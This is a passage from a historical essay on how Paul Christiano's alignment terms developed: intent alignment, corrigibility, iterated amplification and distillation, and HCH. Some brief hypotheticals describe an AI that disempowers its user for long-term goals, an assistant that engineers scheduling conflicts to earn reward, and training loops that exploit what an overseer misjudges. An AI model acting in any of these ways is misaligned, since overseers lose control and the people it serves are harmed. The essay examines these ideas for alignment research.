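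Dai wanted a more exact definition, and suggested calling an AI "X% aligned" if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest value physically possible. Christiano objected that this would give no information about how the AI behaves with the computing power it actually has. For example, an AI's imperfect understanding of people seemed extremely important in practice, but would stop being a problem with unlimited computation. He had no formal definition himself, and expected that one would be easier to find after more progress on the problem.

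In a postscript on the history of his terms, Christiano explained that "control" and "alignment" still differed slightly. The control problem is coping with an AI that may have different preferences from its operator, for example by locking it in a secure box. Alignment means avoiding the difference in preferences altogether. He did not much mind whether this was called "alignment", but he thought it needed a name to separate it from problems like "understanding what humans want" and "solving philosophy".

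### Dai's objection and Christiano's reply

Dai objected that "alignment" was already in use for something broader. Arbital defined AI alignment as the whole topic of how to develop advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes in the real world. Dai believed more people had learned the term from MIRI than from Christiano. Dai worried that when these people read that somebody was cautiously optimistic about Christiano's work on alignment, they would conclude that researchers were close to solving a much broader problem than the writer meant.

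Christiano's 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, shows how easily this could happen. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he explained that his estimate of about 10 per cent for the risk covered only cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and the AI isn't even trying to. The estimate left out most of what people normally worry about, so anyone who quotes it as his figure for all risk from AI will make the error that Dai predicted.

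Dai also thought that the narrow definition implied a judgment about priorities. Rohin Shah had restated it as a division of the whole problem into motivation and competence, in which researchers first build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed. Dai found this division potentially very useful, but it assigned to "competence" some problems that Dai considered crucial and urgent, such as helping people to understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. A well-meaning AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or it might produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai felt that using "alignment" in Christiano's sense was like agreeing that such problems mattered less.

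Christiano replied that MIRI had originally called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". He considered this practically equivalent to his own definition as a research goal, and observed that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted the narrower sense. The broad topic also had an older name, "beneficial AI". Christiano seems to have been right about what most researchers were working on, while Dai was right about Arbital's published definition.

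Christiano partly conceded the point about priorities. In the April essay he had written that he liked broader definitions less because they included problems that were "much less urgent". He now said he shouldn't have written this, because it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research. He still wanted separate words for the two kinds of problem so that people could compare their importance openly.

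Dai said that, if everyone could agree to switch, the best choice on the merits would be "beneficial AI" for the broad topic and "AI alignment" for the narrow one. Christiano was wary of further changes. He had already changed the language on his blog several times at other people's request, and said that doing so "really does make things more and more confusing".

They also disagreed about whether motivation and competence can be separated. Dai imagined an imitation of a well-meaning human that can consult an oracle, a superhuman machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the oracle to work towards something destructive. Shah first called this a failure of competence, but then said that if he had to judge the system as a whole, he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano answered that the human and the oracle together are not aligned in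 situations where the human would ask such a question.

Dai concluded that alignment in this sense is a property of a system in a particular situation, and asked when anyone could call a system aligned without qualification. The question matters for amplification because Hᴬ is also a person who consults machines. It also shows why Christiano still tried to use the older word, "benign", for systems that may not have one coherent aim or that don't resemble optimisers at all.

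### Aligned but not corrigible

Before the April 2018 essay, Dai had also asked whether Christiano used "alignment" and "corrigibility" interchangeably. Christiano answered that if he gave an indirect definition of his long-term values and built an AI that effectively optimised them, the AI would probably disempower him in the short term so that it could expand faster and improve his safety. He would call that AI aligned but not corrigible.

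In the terms Christiano had used around 2015, this AI is a successful ambitious value learner. An act-based agent would leave its user in charge, because users generally prefer to stay in charge. In 2018, Christiano's intuition was that corrigibility implies alignment but alignment does not imply corrigibility. In June 2017 he had claimed only that corrigibility *eventually* leads to aligned behaviour.

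The example is hard to reconcile with Christiano's description, earlier in the same exchange, of alignment as building an AI that is trying to do what you want, "and especially which isn't trying to take your resources or disempower you". The AI in his example is trying to disempower him. The two statements are consistent only if "what you want" means a person's present wishes in one and their long-term values in the other. Christiano later explained that by "want" he meant an idealisation that is hard to define, and Dai replied that most readers would take the word to mean what somebody currently thinks they want. On that everyday reading, an aligned AI would also be corrigible whenever its user wished to stay in control, so "aligned" and "corrigible" would mean nearly the same thing.

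### Intent alignment

Christiano's sense of the word later got its own label, "intent alignment". His April 2018 definition didn't use the label, but he was using it by 2019. In the discussion of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how AI could go wrong, he wrote that he was trying to clarify what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. His talk *AI alignment landscape*, given the same year, presented intent alignment as one part of "making AI go well". When Filan asked him in 2021 what alignment was, he began to define it, then said that "intent alignment" would be a little more specific.

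*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), a paper on the safety of AI systems that use language, attributes the phrase "intent alignment problem" to Christiano's 2018 essay. It also calls Shah's division "intent-competence", although Shah had written "motivation" rather than "intent". Later literature therefore dates both labels to a time when Christiano and Shah were still using other words.

The extra word is useful because people still use "alignment" on its own in several senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want. A conference system that makes fewer booking errors is better aligned in that sense, but only more competent by Christiano's definition. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that some writers call a system misaligned when it departs from what its makers intended,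 and others when its behaviour has harmful results. The paper recommends setting the intended target in advance, so that nobody can reconstruct it afterwards from the consequences.

"Intent" is difficult to apply to a machine. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, asked about a program that infers a person's goals from their behaviour but, because its assumptions about human behaviour are inadequate, may infer and pursue an entirely wrong goal. Kosoy could not see where to draw the line between a program that is wrong about what the user wants and one that is optimising something unrelated. Shah answered that the program, as she described it, was not intent-aligned, though he conceded that the case was fuzzy. He thought it especially clear that the program was not corrigible. Yet Christiano had called A aligned in the apples example, even though A was also wrong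 about what H wanted. The difference may be that A would buy oranges once it learned of its mistake, while Kosoy's program might keep pursuing the wrong goal. If so, judging whether a system has the right intent depends partly on whether it accepts correction.

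## Two names for one framework, 2018: iterated distillation and amplification, and iterated amplification

The training scheme had no settled name while Christiano was changing his words for the safety property. He had called one version ALBA in 2016 and wrote of "iterated capability amplification" in October 2017. Two more names came into use within days of each other in March 2018. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose "iterated distillation and amplification", and Christiano used "iterated amplification".

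### Cotra's summary

Cotra explained the scheme in a guest post on Christiano's blog. The post was online by 5 March 2018, when habryka (2018) recommended it to LessWrong readers as "very understandable" in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. Cotra credited the scheme to Christiano but named it herself, describing it as one "which I call Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA) here". The word "here" suggests she wanted a convenient label for one post. The names of the two steps came from Christiano's ALBA essay.

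Cotra began with much the same trade-off as Christiano in *The Steering Problem*. "Broad" training methods, which reward a system for the eventual consequences of its actions or have it infer people's deepest values, can produce a superhuman system with a slightly wrong objective. "Narrow" methods are safer but keep a system close to known human behaviour. Cotra gave three examples of narrow methods: imitating an expert, inferring a person's near-term aims, and rewarding each choice according to how reasonable it looks. These correspond closely to the three kinds of act-based agent that Christiano had listed around 2015, but Cotra used neither "act-based" nor "approval-directed". She described narrow training as one step in a loop that is supposed to overcome the limits of narrow methods.

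Her example is a personal assistant. A human expert, H, trains a first model, A[0], to do the job roughly as H would. H then delegates to many copies of it: one finds a time for a client's team meetings, another orders lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. The combined system, Amplify(H, A[0]), trains A[1], and the loop continues as in Christiano's version of March 2017. Cotra condensed it into a short program:

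- Start with a randomly initialised A.
- Repeat: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

In the first pass, the random A is no help, so H does all the work.

Cotra listed three conditions that seemed necessary but probably not sufficient. Distillation must preserve alignment, amplification must preserve it too, and at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating to assistants. The first two resemble the lemmas in the ALBA essay, but without the limits that kept each learner weaker than its overseer. Cotra hoped instead that sufficiently narrow training would introduce no new behaviour.

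That is more plausible for imitation than for Cotra's narrow version of reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises the expected sum of its future rewards. Each ALBA learner, by contrast, maximised only the score for its present action. A commenter asked whether Cotra's agent would try to create situations in which some action looked especially reasonable. For example, the assistant might let two meetings clash so that it could earn a reward for sorting them out. The reply was that this could happen, depending on how far ahead the agent looks and how the trainers calculate the rewards.

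Her outline did not mention HCH, corrigibility, reliability amplification or security amplification. She also left the cost of training open, although Christiano had roughly estimated it a year earlier. She wrote of preserving "alignment" a month before Christiano published his definition of the word, so her first readers had to supply their own meaning.

On 8 March, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. In the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, he described the approach as "centered on iterated amplification". Several people wrote "IDA" in the comments. The phrase "iterated amplification" was therefore already in use when the OpenAI paper of October 2018 made it the method's formal name. Christiano had probably shortened it from his own "iterated capability amplification". A LessWrong wiki entry by Pace and jacobjacob (2020) described the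 approach as "named by Paul Christiano", but Pace changed "named" to "spearheaded" the same day.

### Tree search as amplification

Christiano and Cotra both explained the loop by comparing it to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. DeepMind (2017) announced the program on 18 October, and Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the next day. He called AlphaGo Zero "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

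Given a board position, AlphaGo Zero's neural network produces p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of who will win. Before choosing a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which uses p and v to explore possible continuations and concentrate on the promising ones. The search produces a new and usually better set of probabilities, π. The program plays according to π, and training moves p towards it.

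Suppose that p gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds a strong reply to the first move, and π comes out as 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Later the game ends, and the rules give a result, z, of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Silver et al. (2017), describing the successor program AlphaZero, state the quantity that training reduces. Apart from a small term that discourages large weights in the network, it is

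(z − v)² − Σ πᵢ log pᵢ

where the sum runs over the possible moves. If v was 0.4 and the player loses, the first term is (−1.4)², or 1.96, and training lowers v for similar boards. The second term is about 1.14, using natural logarithms, and would fall to its minimum of about 0.80 if p matched π exactly. The improved network then guides the next search, which produces a better π for p to learn from. Christiano wrote that p "chases this moving target".

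In Christiano's comparison, the network is the weak agent A, and tree search is the amplification procedure. Outside Go, A might be a system that answers questions. Amplification would call A several times, first to divide a question into parts and then to answer each part. Training would teach A to give the final answer directly. He did not use the word "distillation" in this essay. Cotra added it five months later, describing p as a distillation of the search and the search as an amplification of p.

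Expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber published in 2017, has the same structure. A slow search acts as the expert, a fast network learns from it, and the network makes the next search stronger.

This kind of training appealed to Christiano because it centres on a procedure for improving a policy, not on a reward function. AlphaGo Zero applies such a procedure repeatedly until the policy stops changing. If researchers found a procedure that made an agent more capable and kept it aligned, the same kind of training could produce a very powerful aligned agent. Christiano thought that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that having an agent "think longer" might.

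The essay describes AlphaGo Zero rather loosely. In an undated forum post, *fig's shortform*, fig objected to the suggestion that the program learns p and v before it begins to search. That order fits AlphaGo Fan, an earlier version that used tree search during play but not during training. AlphaGo Zero searches from its first random games, and without that search there would be no moving target. Christiano also included in the amplification step a "rollout", playing a game to the end to see who wins, but AlphaGo Zero's search evaluates positions with v instead. The actual result of a game corrects the network afterwards, in training. This second mistake matters more for the comparison, because the main check against reality occurs in the step that Cotra called distillation.

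### The missing referee

Human values have no equivalent of z. A commenter on Christiano's prize announcement suggested that if AlphaZero has an H, then H is the fixed calculation that decides who has won. This calculation works on any board, never makes a mistake and needs no help from A, and A can't influence it. In amplification, H consults A, so A's errors can affect H's judgment. The commenter proposed removing some of these advantages from AlphaZero's H to see whether training became unstable.

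Suppose A, in the conference system, wrongly believes that most speakers prefer early sessions. The chair consults A about the timetable, believes it and puts the important talks at eight o'clock. The next agent learns from her timetable and repeats the mistake when she consults it the following year. She might notice the empty rooms, but the training loop doesn't guarantee that she will. In Go, a player with a similar false belief would lose games, and v would fall.

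Charlie Steiner made a similar objection when Christiano's essay reappeared on LessWrong in January 2019. He argued that tree search works as amplification because somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps p grounded in reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable. He said this was part of the motivation for the experiments in the October 2018 paper.

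Steiner then realised that the "tree" in amplification was a task divided into smaller tasks, which made the comparison closer than it had seemed. Another reader suggested that amplification is also grounded, since at some point a person answers without consulting A. Steiner accepted this for collecting training data but still saw a difference. Every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so it provides some information about the quality of play, whereas a chain of questions and answers does not.

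Amplification could also turn into the kind of search that Christiano wanted to avoid. Another entrant in the prize competition, eric_langlois, pointed out that H will be tempted to ask what an action would lead to and how good that outcome is, then repeat this for many actions. H would in effect be running a tree search with human judgments in place of v, and the search would find any situation that H overrates. Langlois doubted that anyone could write rules that reliably prevent this. The reply in the thread was that in one version of the scheme, early agents learn only to be corrigible, and learn their users' values much later. This reduces the temptation only if H can recognise which questions amount to a search over outcomes.

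AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, drew a more hopeful lesson from Go by distinguishing capability from alignment within the game. A capable but badly aligned program would be very good at steering games towards positions that it rates highly for some arbitrary reason. AlphaGo Zero could briefly behave like this if its network overrated a bad position, because the search would look for ways to reach it. But the search would also reveal that the positions that follow are worse than predicted, and the program would correct its estimate. On this account, the search improves both capability and alignment, and retraining the network slightly damages both because the network only approximates the search. The program improves overall because the gains exceed the losses.

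Mennen proposed this as the model for IDA. Distillation can damage alignment somewhat, as long as the next amplification step repairs the damage. This requirement is weaker than Cotra's, which is that both steps preserve alignment, and it may be easier to meet. But amplification must then detect errors, relying only on the human overseer where AlphaGo Zero relies on the rules of Go.

### The October 2018 paper

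Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) first presented iterated amplification as a machine-learning method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They used Amplifyᴴ(X) to denote a team made up of a human expert, H, and several copies of a learning agent, X. X learns from this team the way it would ordinarily learn from H.

In their version, the team answers questions. H might have to decide which of two designs for a city's transport system is better. H asks X to compare their usefulness, then their costs, then their risks, and weighs the answers. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

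1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the program records every subquestion and answer.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's part in the work.
3. H′ and X together answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give the team's answers directly.

H′ reduces human work. It only has to learn how H divides problems and combines answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the problems.

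This is Cotra's loop with a different emphasis. She presented a series of agents, A[0], A[1] and so on, and asked whether alignment would survive each round. Christiano and colleagues had one agent that learns continuously, and they were mainly concerned with where a training signal could come from when people can neither do a task nor judge whether it has been done well. They wrote that X "chases this moving target", nearly the same words that Christiano had used about AlphaGo Zero. They explained that their method differed from expert iteration because it had no external objective. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement of 22 October, described the same difference by saying that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

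The paper tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H. X did nearly as well as a model trained on correct answers, and it used 6,000 to 24,000 example decomposition steps per problem instead of tens of millions of solved examples.

Few of the older terms survived:

| Earlier essays | October 2018 paper |
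|---|---|
| amplification | kept, as Amplifyᴴ(X) |
| H, the human expert | kept |
| A, the weak agent | X |
| overseer | "expert" |
| distillation | no special name; X "learns from" the team |
| HCH | no name, but "an exponentially large team of copies of H" |
| aligned | only "misaligned behavior", in the abstract |
| approval-directed, act-based, ALBA, benign, corrigible | absent |

The title also changes what "amplifying" applies to. In 2016, capability amplification strengthened a weak agent, A. In the title, the human expert is weak and the learner is strong. Cotra had used the word both ways, since in her post H uses the AI to amplify H's own ability. The procedure is the same either way, but the title emphasizes what people gain from it.

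The reference list includes 2017 work on expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero, but it omits all of Christiano's blog essays on amplification and does not mention Cotra. Someone who knew the idea only from this paper could easily conclude that it began as expert iteration without a reward, although Christiano had described the alternating steps in ALBA more than a year before either method appeared.

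### A very general framework

In a November 2018 comment, a month after the paper, Christiano used the name more broadly, calling iterated amplification "a very general framework" for algorithms with two parts. The first is any procedure that makes an agent more capable. The second is any procedure that uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent. Each part takes the other's output as its input. He usually thought of the second as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, though the October experiments had used ordinary supervised learning.

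Christiano treated even the safety property as replaceable, hoping that both steps would preserve "alignment (or benigness, corrigibility, or some similar invariant)". He also brought back a condition from ALBA that Cotra's summary had left out, that each expert must be smart enough relative to the agent it trains. He no longer considered the human "an essential part" and thought the process might start instead from a simple core of corrigible reasoning.

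Christiano was trying to work out how the framework related to other proposals. Recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the next system, fitted the framework, although its developers had developed it mostly independently. Debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, didn't obviously fit, but Christiano and its co-inventor Geoffrey Irving expected that either both methods would work or neither would. Christiano presented the framework mainly as a tool for analysis. He thought researchers would probably arrive at training methods of this form even without reading his work, and he worried that naming the form might have made it harder for them to get due credit.

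Christiano found the framework useful because it divided a large problem into two that looked easier, although he expected one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty. But the name "iterated amplification" is so broad that predictions about it are hard to interpret. When Wei Dai asked Ofer, a commenter on the AlphaGo Zero essay, how competitive aligned IDA agents would be, Ofer first had to choose a definition. In the narrow one, distillation is supervised learning plus whatever makes it safe. In the broad one, people build stronger and stronger safe systems with whatever tools they have, which could include putting alignment researchers in a room with a whiteboard. Using the narrow definition, Ofer gave a 5 per cent chance that an aligned system would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 30 per cent chance that it would take at most ten times as long.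 We can infer little about the broad version from these estimates, because it excludes almost nothing.

Researchers connected with Ought kept Cotra's name for the framework. In *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) wrote that the October 2018 paper "implements IDA", although that paper never uses the term. They attributed the guest post to "Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra".

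They also gave "distillation" a precise role. Once a model has solved a problem by splitting it into parts, it learns to produce the answer in a single call. For instance, it can multiply 8 by 17 by adding 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, then learn to give 136 directly. After enough rounds, it might solve 384 × 19 without any intermediate steps. Evans and colleagues warned that a small network may be unable to learn to answer directly, and that no model can generally compress an exponentially large tree of calls into one. But an approximation can be enough, as it is for AlphaZero's network, which plays chess extremely well though not perfectly.

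Another variant, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls "imitative amplification", trains a model to imitate a human who has access to that same model.

### Old essays in the new collection

A week after OpenAI's announcement, Christiano began reprinting his older essays under the new name. In the introduction, he wrote that "Benign model-free RL describes iterated amplification". That essay dates from March 2017 and contains neither of the 2018 names. Its reward learning and robustness together make up the step that Cotra, and Christiano in his November comment, called distillation. The new description is accurate, but it can give the impression that Christiano had used one name and one division of the problem all along.

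In the collection, Christiano placed the essays on approval-directed agents, bootstrapping, HCH and corrigibility under "Basic intuition". He had offered approval-directed agents in 2014 as an alternative to goal-directed ones, and now they were background to a training scheme, though he thought the intuitions might be more important than the scheme. The next part, "The scheme", contains Cotra's post, "Benign model-free RL", a talk from Ought, the October paper and the essay on AlphaGo Zero, in that order. Christiano described the first four as variants of one idea and advised readers to concentrate on whichever they found clearest.

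In the preface, Christiano called iterated amplification "a research program rather than a worked out solution". The OpenAI announcement had called it a technique, and the paper had called it a training strategy. When a reader later asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano answered that "iterated amplification (IDA)" was a plausible algorithm, though not yet fleshed out, and that he would call it a training strategy rather than a paradigm. By then he was using Cotra's abbreviation for his own term.

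The collection omits the ALBA essay, where Christiano first paired "amplification" with "distillation". In the part of the collection that sets out the scheme, the two terms first appear together in Cotra's guest post, which Christiano reprinted on 30 November 2018. Readers could easily assume that Cotra had named the steps as well as the loop.

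## How readers coped with the changing terms, 2018–2020

By the spring of 2018, readers knew Christiano's proposal by at least three names. Several readers later described publicly what they had misunderstood, and Christiano sometimes replied. These exchanges show that even well-informed readers were often confused, but the new names were only one cause.

### Dai's complaint

Wei Dai posted *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* shortly before Christiano published his April 2018 definition of "aligned". In the discussion, one commenter wrote about "Paul's IDA approach", another about something that "happens in ALBA", and Dai about "the iterated amplification of an impoverished overseer". They all meant the same scheme. The mixture of names doesn't seem to have misled anyone, but the word "corrigibility" did cause trouble.

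Dai's post was about security amplification, which divides tasks into pieces too small to contain an attack. Dai argued that agents who see only such pieces would lose much of what people know about being corrigible. For instance, an agent that understands the conference chair poorly may not realise that it is acting against her wishes. Dai relied on Christiano's June 2017 essay, in which a corrigible agent helps people make better decisions and clarify their preferences. Helping in these ways seemed to require an almost human understanding of the user. In the discussion, however, Christiano said he hoped to start from a core of reasoning that would become good at understanding users only through amplification.

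Dai admitted to having "seriously misunderstood" the term and asked whether its meaning had changed since the essay. Dai also offered to publish a correction and asked Christiano to complete the sentence "It actually means ___." Christiano replied that he had no simple definition. He had meant an agent that helps to the best of its abilities, however limited they are, but he said even this wasn't exactly right. He added that the essay had been unclear and that his thinking had become much sharper since. Dai therefore added a note at the top of the post saying only that Christiano uses the word somewhat differently, and directed readers to the discussion.

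Christiano apologised for the trouble. He was unsure how much of his early thinking to publish because it changed so often, and he conceded that people who engaged with it were aiming at "a moving target". Dai replied that, among the people Dai had debated at length online, Christiano wrote the essays that were "hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand". Dai wished Christiano would give more details and try harder to anticipate misreadings.

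One of Dai's examples was a paragraph in Christiano's essay on security amplification about a system that first works out what the user wants and then works out which behaviour is best according to those values. Christiano meant it to show how a system could become incorrigible. Suppose the conference system's best guess is that the chair likes early starts. If it chooses what is best according to that guess, it will schedule every session for seven o'clock. If it chooses what to do *given that this is only a guess*, it may check with her first. Dai had assumed that the system's estimate of what the user wants would include its uncertainty, and so had looked for a subtler point in the paragraph. Another participant, William, had also misread it.

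Dai estimated from these two cases that "probably >80%" of readers were confused, and thought that one more sentence, explaining what a corrigible system should do instead, would have prevented the misunderstanding. Christiano agreed that the paragraph was confusing but doubted that he could write the sentence well, because he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do.

Dai also had trouble with an idea that had changed without a change of name. In March 2016, a month after the ALBA essay, Dai described the first agent, A¹, as something like a digital copy of a person who works for one day and then starts afresh, and asked Christiano to say if this was wrong. Christiano didn't object. That October, he introduced security amplification, which made this description obsolete. In the new version, the early agents see only fragments of a task and lack human common sense and even ordinary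 understanding of language. In 2018, Dai wrote of "just now realizing" how alien their thinking must be, and wished Christiano had published a warning to "throw out all your old intuitions".

### Two critics with incomplete pictures

Stuart Armstrong had argued with Christiano about ALBA in 2017. He based his March 2018 critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, mainly on a single post. His notation, with agents called A[0] and A[n] and a step called Amplify(H, A[0]), suggests that the post was Cotra's summary, which doesn't mention corrigibility. In *The limits of corrigibility*, of 10 April, Armstrong reported that Dai had told him he had missed a key part of the idea. He then wrote a second critique, using other posts to work out what Christiano meant by "corrigibility".

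Eliezer Yudkowsky had followed the essays even longer and had suggested both "act-based" and the name HCH. In March 2018 he wrote *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which refers readers to "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" for a description of the approach. He used the names of an algorithm (ALBA), a framework (Iterated Distillation and Amplification) and one open problem (capability amplification) for the same proposal.

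Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme he was criticising. He was unsure what its agents were supposed to be like. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But he remembered Christiano describing agents that were less intelligent than an average person and would work for only a day, and he doubted that any number of those would even invent the wheel.

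Yudkowsky was most interested in exact imitation. A perfect copy of a well-meaning person would have that person's motives, and so would avoid the usual dangers of training a system to earn high scores. Christiano replied that he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and that his approach didn't rely on it. The ALBA essay, which Yudkowsky cited, already described training each learner on scores from an overseer. Christiano largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the difficulties, "though not his account of my current beliefs".

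### Leike's comment on recursive reward modelling

Misunderstandings also affected a team designing a similar method. In November 2018 Jan Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. It proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help a person evaluate a more capable agent, and described this as an instance of iterated amplification. On 20 November Vika (2018) told LessWrong readers about the paper in *New safety research agenda*, and Dai asked whether the work was a subset of Christiano's agenda, since Christiano had talked about something very similar.

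Leike answered, "I'm not entirely sure", and added that other people seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda too. While developing their method, he and his colleagues had thought amplification was "quite different" from it. They had taken amplification to mean the approach their paper calls "imitating expert reasoning", a label they chose after consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller. By the time of his comment, Leike understood amplification as a broad framework for training systems with a human in the loop. He counted debate, recursive reward modelling and even AlphaGo as instances, and wrote, "It's not obvious to me what isn't." In his reply, Christiano described iterated amplification as a very general framework.

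Leike didn't say which essays his team had read. Someone who knew only the October 2018 paper could reasonably have reached the same conclusion, because the learner in that paper is trained to reproduce a team's answers. ALBA is much closer to recursive reward modelling, since the overseer in ALBA scores what the learner does. Dai, who had been discussing ALBA with Christiano since at least March 2016, noticed the similarity immediately. This suggests that readers who had learned the older vocabulary could recognise connections that the newer expositions obscured, although Leike didn't blame either set of names.

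### Rice's question about the recursive approaches

Issa Rice tried to deal with the vocabulary systematically by compiling a wiki list of terms that Christiano often uses. Its 28 entries contain 38 expressions, and one entry covers "HCH", "Strong HCH", "Weak HCH" and "Humans consulting HCH". But few entries are old and new names for the same thing. "Bootstrapping" overlaps with "amplification", and "benign" with "aligned", but most of the others, such as "red teaming" (deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail), refer to something separate. A newcomer would have had to learn most of the list even if Christiano had never renamed anything.

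Rice also asked on LessWrong how the recursive approaches to alignment differed. Rice listed eight of them, including ALBA, HCH, IDA, debate and meta-execution, and suggested nine features for comparing them, such as who divides up the questions, who gives the feedback and how deep the recursion goes. Rice offered to turn the answers into a table.

The main respondent said that some of the items were not approaches to alignment at all, because nobody could build them. The respondent sorted them by whether they could be built, and by whether the system learns to perform a task or to supply rewards for training another system:

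| Name | Can anyone build it? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weak HCH, strong HCH | No, it needs unlimited computation | Task performance |
| Factored cognition | Yes, with people alone, but inefficiently | Task performance |
| Factored evaluation | Yes, with people alone, but inefficiently | Rewards |
| Iterated amplification (IDA) | Yes, with machine learning | Task performance |
| Recursive reward modelling | Yes, with machine learning | Rewards |

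Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can solve arbitrary tasks by dividing the thinking into small pieces. Factored evaluation applies the same idea to judging work. The respondent called meta-execution a component of other approaches and said debate wasn't really recursive.

ALBA is absent from the table. Rice hadn't looked into it because of a "vague impression" that iterated amplification had superseded it, and the respondent left it out for the same reason. Rice then asked why IDA belonged only with the approaches that learn tasks, since its distillation step could also use rewards. The respondent replied that the answer covered only imitation-based IDA, which was the standard example and the one most explainers used. ALBA would have been a ready example of IDA that uses rewards. The change of name probably did some harm here, because both readers took the old name as a sign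 that the essay was no longer worth reading.

The respondent's original answer had also mistakenly said that weak HCH uses linear recursion, in which each person passes one question to one other person. This is enough to calculate 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, since the first person can ask for 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and multiply the answer by 5. In tree recursion, a person can pass on several questions. Rice pointed out that Christiano had mentioned a "branching factor" in comments on the original HCH essay, which describes the weak form. The respondent first suggested that Christiano must have meant strong HCH, because people nearly always used "HCH" for the strong form.

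Rice then looked for an example of weak HCH and couldn't see how a single chain of people would answer a question like "Should I get laser eye surgery?" Rice also found that Alex Zhu's introduction to the agenda described weak HCH as a tree. Either Zhu or the respondent had to be wrong, and Rice had "no idea which". The respondent reread both sources, found that Zhu was right, and corrected the answer. It took the two readers several rounds of comments to establish that both forms use trees.

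Another reader asked whether meta-execution was just a more sophisticated way of doing amplification. The respondent thought so but wasn't sure, hadn't seen people discuss it much recently, and suggested asking Christiano or "someone else who was around earlier than I was".

Some of the confusion came from ordinary words that Christiano had never renamed. Rice asked how IDA could approximate HCH, given that the agents in HCH are human and those in IDA eventually become superhuman. The respondent explained that "agent" could mean either the human-level worker at each point of the tree or the whole system, and that only the whole system becomes superhuman.

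### Nguyen's explainer and the letter D

Chi Nguyen wrote a long introduction to IDA during a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2019, and published it a year later without revising it. Nguyen had no background in machine learning or AI safety and spent about four weeks on the project. Nguyen wrote it because people who didn't work on IDA were "often confused about how exactly to understand the agenda", and because Nguyen knew of no account that was both complete and easy to follow.

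Nguyen preferred to be "wrong rather than vague", so that others could find the mistakes. Christiano reviewed between a third and a half of the draft, and Nguyen printed his comments unchanged beside the text they corrected. For example, Nguyen had described IDA as a safe version of self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. The comparison with AlphaGo Zero made this a natural conclusion, but Christiano said that self-play wasn't particularly relevant. Nguyen had also written that IDA should prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano answered that it was meant to prevent only *intentional* catastrophic actions.

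A third correction concerned a view Christiano himself had expressed. Nguyen reported Christiano's view from April 2018 that a corrigible system is also aligned, and quoted Christiano's example. Christiano commented, "I don't really think this is true", but acknowledged that he might well have said it. Nguyen had reported the view accurately, but it was out of date.

Rohin Shah found this format more useful than a corrected text because it showed what readers were probably getting wrong. But the corrections also raised new questions. One commenter concluded from Christiano's remark that neither corrigibility nor intent alignment implied the other, and asked what a corrigible system that was *not* intent-aligned would look like. The first reply described the opposite, an assistant that is intent-aligned but not corrigible because its user wants it to act on its own best guesses. Another reader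 suggested a fan fiction character, but someone objected that this character did seem intent-aligned, and the commenters did not agree on an example.

In an explainer, Nguyen called the agenda "Iterated Amplification" and abbreviated it as "IDA". A reader asked, "what's the D doing there?" Nguyen replied that many people called the agenda IDA, but the "official" name was Iterated Amplification, after the title of Christiano's sequence, so the explainer used both. A footnote mentioned this, but Nguyen admitted that the combination was far from ideal. Another reader objected mainly to the phrase "stands for", since no word in "Iterated Amplification" begins with D, and suggested spelling out "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" once and then using "Iterated Amplification" as the short form. Rice's wiki also gives IDA as the abbreviation for both names.

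The omission of "distillation" from "iterated amplification" mattered to at least one reader. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Nguyen had also posted the explainer, had first heard of the method as a way to solve hard problems by dividing them up, and had dismissed it as too slow for practical use. If the conference system had to consult thousands of copies of itself before answering each email, systems that needed less computation would displace it. The commenter was glad that the abbreviation included distillation, the half of the method that in theory removes the delay.

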